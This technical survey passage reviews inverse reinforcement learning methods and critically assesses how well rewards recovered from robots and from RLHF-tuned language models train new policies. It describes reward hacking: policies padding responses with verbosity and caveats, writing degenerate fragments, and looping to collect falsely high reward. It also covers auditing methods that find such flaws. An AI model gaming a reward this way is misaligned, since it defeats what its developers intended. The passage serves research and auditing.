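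| Side of the goal cube | BC-IRL, new policy | AIRL, new policy | BC-IRL, old policy | AIRL, old policy | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 m | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

For moderately larger cubes, the AIRL and BC-IRL rewards were both more useful than the policies trained with them. For the largest cube, AIRL's reward was no better than its old policy. The comparison does not include a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, so it's unclear whether BC-IRL's 0.76 is due to a flaw in the reward or a task that is difficult for PPO.

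AIRL passed the ordinary retraining test here, with a success rate of 0.96 on the original goals. Episodes last only 20 steps, and reaching for a point may be easier to reward correctly than walking or steering around a wall. In a third task, with a three-fingered robot hand and a single demonstration, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended about 6 millimeters from the goal when the hand started in new positions, compared with 12 millimeters for AIRL's.

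To save time, BC-IRL updates its learner policy once per reward update and continues from the previous weights. It therefore optimizes the reward to improve the current learner by one step, which does not ensure that the final reward can train a new policy from scratch. BC-IRL also needs demonstrations that include actions, and a reinforcement learning algorithm whose policy update depends directly on the reward. This rules out SAC, which updates the policy through an estimate of $Q$.

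### Rewards without a learner policy

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, compute a reward from the demonstrations alone. They use the successor representation, which describes a state-action pair by how often the demonstrator will visit each state-action pair afterwards, with later visits discounted. The reward is the length ($\ell^2$ norm) of the resulting vector. A network learns the representation with the same kind of update that reinforcement learning uses for $Q$, so the reward doesn't depend on the policy later trained on it.

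In the four-cell corridor with a discount of 0.9, a demonstrator who starts by moving right in cell 2 visits that state-action pair with weight 1, "right" in cell 3 with weight 0.9, and "stay" in the dock with a total weight of 8.1. The learned reward for "right" in cell 2 is therefore $\sqrt{1^2+0.9^2+8.1^2}=8.21$. It is 9.06 for "right" in cell 3 and 10 for staying in the dock. These rewards are close to the discounted values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and far from the ground-truth rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The learned reward is easy to learn from because it already reflects future rewards.

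In tasks that end, this construction can reward the robot more for delaying than for finishing. Suppose the episode stops when the robot reaches the dock. The demonstrator then makes few visits after cell 2, and the rewards are 1.35 for "right" in cell 2 and 1 for "right" in cell 3. Walking to the dock from cell 2 earns a return of 2.25. If undemonstrated moves earn about 0, going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever earns 7.08. The norm is never negative, so it favors long episodes, as the formula $-\log(1-D)$ does.

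Azad and colleagues intend their reward for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy trains on a fixed set of recordings and doesn't explore. Such a policy would be unlikely to discover the back-and-forth route. As a further safeguard, the method adds random noise to demonstrated states and actions during training, and lowers the reward for the altered versions according to how far they are from the originals. Azad and colleagues warn that this works only near the demonstrations, and that a policy that explores could still find falsely high rewards further away. Retraining a policy with exploration would expose this problem.

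They report results competitive with behavioral cloning, and with offline algorithms that have the true reward, on simulated robot tasks from D4RL and ManiSkill. This is good evidence that the reward supports offline training, but weaker evidence of the reward's quality, since an offline algorithm that stays close to expert recordings can do well even with a poor reward.

The loop-free method of Chen and colleagues also avoids a learner. Its diffusion model of the expert's actions leaves open an offset $b(s)$ to the $Q$ values in each state. The method picks the offset that makes the implied rewards,

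$$Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma\big(V(s')+b(s')\big),$$

as small as possible on average, measured by their squares. It also sets the value to zero in states where an episode has ended. Without the offset, results were worse on every task in their tests.

Preferring small rewards is a reasonable convention, but the true reward need not be small. In the three-state example, if arriving in G or X ended the episode, the method would give both states a value of 0 and put the demonstrator's whole preference, a difference of 9, on the choice of action in S. A new policy trained on that reward would go to X if someone swapped the effects of the actions. Chen and colleagues tested new policies only in the original environment, so they didn't test for this failure.

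Chen and colleagues trained SAC policies on the recovered rewards in three mazes and a simulated kitchen, with five runs each. In most settings, these policies were the best or nearly the best when compared with baselines that included AIRL, IQ-Learn and several adversarial methods built on diffusion models. The results plot the baselines as curves over training and the new method as a single final score, which makes it hard to tell whether the baselines' scores also come from freshly trained policies. For a robot hand that manipulates a pen and for a block-pushing task, they trained no policies and only checked whether each reward could separate good trajectories from bad ones, which is an easier test to pass.

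They also correlated each learned reward with the true one on the same samples. The correlation averaged 0.77 over the six tasks for their method, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for *IQ-Learn*. *IQ-Learn* had reported 0.99 for Hopper. The tasks differ, but the lower figure in this independent test suggests that the original result doesn't hold generally.

The main practical gain is speed. The method took 0.43 hours on the smallest maze and 1.87 hours in the kitchen, including training the diffusion model, while the fastest baselines took 1.38 and 3.33 hours. It needs no interaction with the environment during training, but it does need recordings from a simple reference policy, such as one that acts at random. Its results got worse when Chen and colleagues halved the number of demonstrations, and worse again when they used a quarter.

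Other recent methods keep a loop but remove the adversarial classifier. According to Chen and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the one behind PIRO (2025), PIRO stabilizes training by limiting how much the reward can change in each update. GenPQR has no loop and needs only a classifier and a few regressions.

### Cost and outside checks

| Change | Interaction needed to learn the reward | Retraining test by its proposers | Retraining test by others |
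|---|---|---|---|
| *f-IRL* | Ten episodes per reward update | Four walking robots | Passed from the original starting points, failed from new ones |
| IRL++ | Five learners, about 50 million steps each | Four walking robots | None |
| Evolved shaping | 19,200 shortened training runs, in a simulator | Four walking robots, three of them also with changed dynamics | None |
| Several tasks | One learner for each task and target, 30 in all | Robot arm, including an unseen task | None |
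| BC-IRL | About the same as AIRL | A point, a robot arm and a robot hand | None |
| SR-Reward | None beyond the demonstrations | Offline training only | None |
| Loop-free recovery | Recordings from a reference policy | Three mazes and a kitchen | None |

Szot and colleagues' independent test of *f-IRL* was small and used PPO instead of SAC, so it doesn't contradict the results on walking robots. The walking robots also never had to start from unfamiliar positions, so a reward can pass the tests on all four robots and still give no guidance far from the demonstrations.

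Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so good results for a rival are more convincing than good results for their own method. By that standard, maximum-entropy learning has the strongest result, because it nearly matched the new method in the experiments of *f-IRL*. It did worse in Szot and colleagues' experiments. Even when they computed the maximum-entropy solution exactly, new policies in the original setting ended at a squared distance of 0.30 from the goal, ten times BC-IRL's figure, although the standard error was 0.40.

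## Which rewards can be recovered from language models?

Language models are a convenient test case for inverse reinforcement learning because the hidden reward is often a neural network that the experimenter can query. Researchers have recovered rewards that agree well with the originals and can train new policies, but they tested these rewards on small models and under easier conditions than those in control tasks.

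### Working back from a tuned model

Developers often tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and then train the language model, usually with PPO, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the result close to the language model they started from, the baseline $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the objective is

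$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the baseline.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the tuned model is the demonstrator, and the aim is to reconstruct $R$ from its responses. Most studies treat a whole response as one action that ends the episode. Shaping can then only add a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the choice between responses.

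The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi_E(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x).$$

The log ratio resembles the output of an ideal discriminator in adversarial imitation. But its denominator is the fixed baseline instead of the current learner, so the reward doesn't shrink to zero as a policy improves.

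For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one polite and one rude. The baseline gives the polite response 20% of the time and the tuned model 60%. The log ratios are 1.10 for the polite response and −0.69 for the rude one. A fresh copy of the baseline, trained on these values as rewards with a penalty weight of 1, also ends up polite 60% of the time.

If the developers had stopped tuning when the model was polite 40% of the time, the difference between the two recovered rewards would be 0.98 instead of 1.79. The recovered reward therefore explains the tuned model's behavior, and it matches the reward model only if tuning reached the optimum, which PPO doesn't guarantee.

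### A reward learned by comparing two models

Computing the log ratio directly requires both models' probabilities for every response. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, need only samples. For each prompt, they take one response from the tuned model and four from the baseline, and train a network to pick out the tuned model's response. The network gives each candidate a score $R_\theta$, and its probability of picking candidate $i$ is

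$$\frac{\exp R_\theta(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R_\theta(x,y_j)}.$$

To see why this recovers the log ratio, consider how likely the five responses are if candidate $i$ came from the tuned model. The likelihood is $\pi_E(y_i\mid x)$ times the baseline's probabilities for the other four, which equals

$$\frac{\pi_E(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}\;\prod_{j}\pi_0(y_j\mid x).$$

The product is the same for every candidate, so only the ratio affects the best guess. Beigi and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

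They tested the method with five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the baseline and three seeds. The reward network had 98 million parameters and trained on 50,000 pairs of responses. They also ran a retraining test, called forward verification, which started from the baseline and used the same PPO settings that produced the tuned model. In the table, the reward gap is the ground-truth reward that the new policy loses relative to the tuned model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the new policy's response, so 50% means GPT-4 had no preference overall.

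| Original reward model | Rank correlation | Same choice between two responses | Reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 0.13 | 48.5% ± 2.2 |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 0.06 | 49.2% ± 1.9 |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 0.16 | 47.8% ± 2.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 48.9% ± 2.0 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 0.26 | 45.8% ± 2.5 |

The highest correlation across the five configurations is 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The correlations are still high compared with those in control tasks. The two rewards also agreed on 89–93% of the responses in their top tenth, which matter most once a policy starts to optimize the reward.

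Beigi and colleagues retrained because a high correlation, they warn, "does not guarantee" the same optimization landscape. Two rewards can agree on average but differ where they most affect policy updates. Four of the five new policies are statistically indistinguishable from the tuned model by win rate. The ArmoRM policy is slightly worse, and its reward also had the lowest correlation.

Two of the paper's other claims are weaker than they look. It reports that the new policies recover 96–99% of the gain from tuning. Elsewhere it gives average rewards of 2.15 for the baseline, 4.55 for the tuned model and 4.41 for the new policy, which works out to 94% of the gain. (4.41 is 97% of 4.55, so the higher figures may be shares of the total reward.)

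The win rates are better evidence than the low KL divergence that the paper also cites. The KL divergence between the new policies and the tuned model averages 0.026. That is more than half the divergence between the untuned baseline and the tuned model, which is only 0.046 even though the baseline wins just 18.2% of comparisons.

Recovering a reward isn't the best way to copy the tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, reached a ground-truth reward of 4.52 and a win rate of 49.6%. Supervised imitation of the tuned model's responses did worse, at 3.78 and 38.5%. The recovered reward has the advantage that people can break it into parts and examine them.

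### Finding the reward model's flaws

A reward model usually has flaws, and a language model tuned on it may exploit them, for instance by writing needlessly long answers. A faithful reconstruction of the reward model should have the same flaws, so Beigi and colleagues use their reconstruction to look for them.

One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward model's last layer is linear, so its score becomes a sum of feature contributions. The method flags as suspect the features that contribute unusually much on known examples of reward hacking. In a setup where the reward model favored longer responses, it flagged 22 features, which grouped into verbosity, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

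Tuning the model further on an edited reward that penalizes the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the recovered reward contains usable information about the flaws. The method requires roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of the hacking, so it can't find a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed.

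### Tests on toxicity

In an earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) worked with a simpler reward. They tuned two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then fitted a linear reward to the language model's internal representations so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text by a margin. The recovered rewards classified 84.2% and 88.5% of test sentences correctly.

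The next table shows how often the models wrote toxic continuations after new tuning runs, over 15 seeds.

| Model | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Tuned on the original reward | 6.71% ± 0.37 | 22.16% ± 1.16 |
| Tuned on the recovered reward | 6.15% ± 1.02 | 22.29% ± 0.55 |
| Tuned on a reward recovered from a badly tuned model | 16.51% ± 3.24 | 23.60% ± 0.46 |

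The recovered reward worked as well as the original for the smaller model. The larger model's result is not very informative, because the original reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. In the last row, the demonstrator had barely changed during tuning. The smaller model's reward then classified sentences no better than chance, and training on it made the model more toxic.

Joselowitz and colleagues also compared 60 rewards, one from each epoch of training. Eight classified text about equally well, but some gave high positive scores to clean text and others strongly negative scores to toxic text. They interpret these differences as different human preferences, but some of the variation may be only a constant shift, which has no meaning.

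In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Retraining SmolLM2-360M with their recovered reward gave a toxicity of about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the original.

Their direct measurements are less favorable. They computed a version of the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 2, on Pythia-410M. The version of their method that classified best was 0.822 from the original reward, while the standard maximum-entropy method it builds on was 0.709 away. The paper says the best classifier had the lowest distance, but a version that used true toxicity labels to find the failures had a lower one, 0.628, which was the lowest of all. The paper proves that the extra constraints rule out some rewards, but the remaining rewards are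 not necessarily closer to the original.

The distance subtracts one average from all the scores instead of one for each prompt, so it can count harmless differences between prompts as errors.

### Keeping a range of rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models of up to 8 billion parameters by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of fixed text features. The method estimates a mean and a variance for each weight. It processes the pairs of responses in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's estimates.

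On toxicity, the recovered reward was higher for the tuned model's response in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a helpfulness task, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

The variances shrank from round to round, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence of reduced ambiguity. But with this kind of model, the best-fitting variances satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}+(\text{a term that is never negative}),$$

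so they can't grow, even if someone assigns the preferences by flipping a coin. Shrinking variances show that the estimate has become more confident, but not that it is right.

The retraining test is more informative. When PPO optimized the average reward from round 1, the language model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as with the original reward, over five runs. But a reward estimated in a single round was slightly more accurate at identifying the right response than the five-round reward (76.0% against 75.2%), so accuracy on pairs didn't predict which reward a policy could exploit. The round 1 reward was estimated from only a fifth of the data, so the improvement may come from more data rather than the Bayesian procedure.

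The variances may still help show where the reward is unreliable. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tested whether different signals could identify the affected responses. Ranking responses by reward variance placed an affected response above a clean one 86–88% of the time, compared with 55–58% for a toxicity classifier's output, which is close to chance.

### Rewards inside the language model

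Some methods read the reward directly from a language model's probabilities, without a separate reward network. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the log ratio between a tuned model and a reference model, summed over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to predict the words of expert responses. Li and colleagues treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token is then a shaped version of the reward, like AIRL's $f$ at convergence. Log-probabilities are never positive, so using them alone would favor short responses. Li and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning, which largely removes this bias.

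Further training on this reward improved the fine-tuned versions of four base models. But this training started from the fine-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward could train a policy that had not already learned from the demonstrations. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that rewards read from a language model's probabilities generalize worse than those from a separate reward model, because they rely more on particular tokens.

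Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) also extract rewards during fine-tuning in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mainly to train better language models rather than to reconstruct an existing reward.

### Judging these tests by the standard for control tasks

| Source | New policy trained on the recovered reward | What changed between learning and testing | Repetitions |
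|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Yes, from the baseline | Same base model and PPO settings | 3 seeds |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Yes, from the untuned model | Prompts from a second dataset | 15 seeds |
| Patel and colleagues | Yes, from the base model | Held-out prompts | Spread given for the distances |
| Bou and colleagues | Yes, from the base model | Held-out prompts | 5 runs |
| Li and colleagues | Only from the fine-tuned model | New instruction benchmarks | Four base models |

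Four of the five studies trained a new policy on the reward, which many papers on control tasks never do. Their tests of transfer are weaker. Several studies changed the prompts, but none reports training a different language model on the recovered reward. Beigi and colleagues repeated their reconstruction with features from three language models and got correlations of 0.88 to 0.89. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not that one reward works for several policies. None separates the variance between recovered rewards from the variance between policies trained on the same reward. The three toxicity studies also come from one group at Imperial College London, so they are not independent checks on one another.

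Several features make rewards easier to recover for language models than in control tasks. A new policy starts as a copy of the baseline, whose responses the reward network has already seen, rather than from random behavior. The HalfCheetah and PointMaze reward networks probably hadn't seen how untrained policies behave. The KL penalty keeps the new policy near familiar responses. The dynamics can't change, since adding a token to a text has the same result whichever model writes it, so it does no harm if the learned reward depends on them.

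The main difficulty is that the samples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. PPO can find text that neither the baseline nor the tuned model would write, such as the fragments it produced with Bou and colleagues' round 1 reward. A weaker penalty or a longer training run would be a harder test of the recovered reward. Most of these methods also need the baseline model, which someone auditing a commercial model may not have. When a language model works through many steps with outside tools, the next state depends on how the tools respond, so changing dynamics become a problem again.
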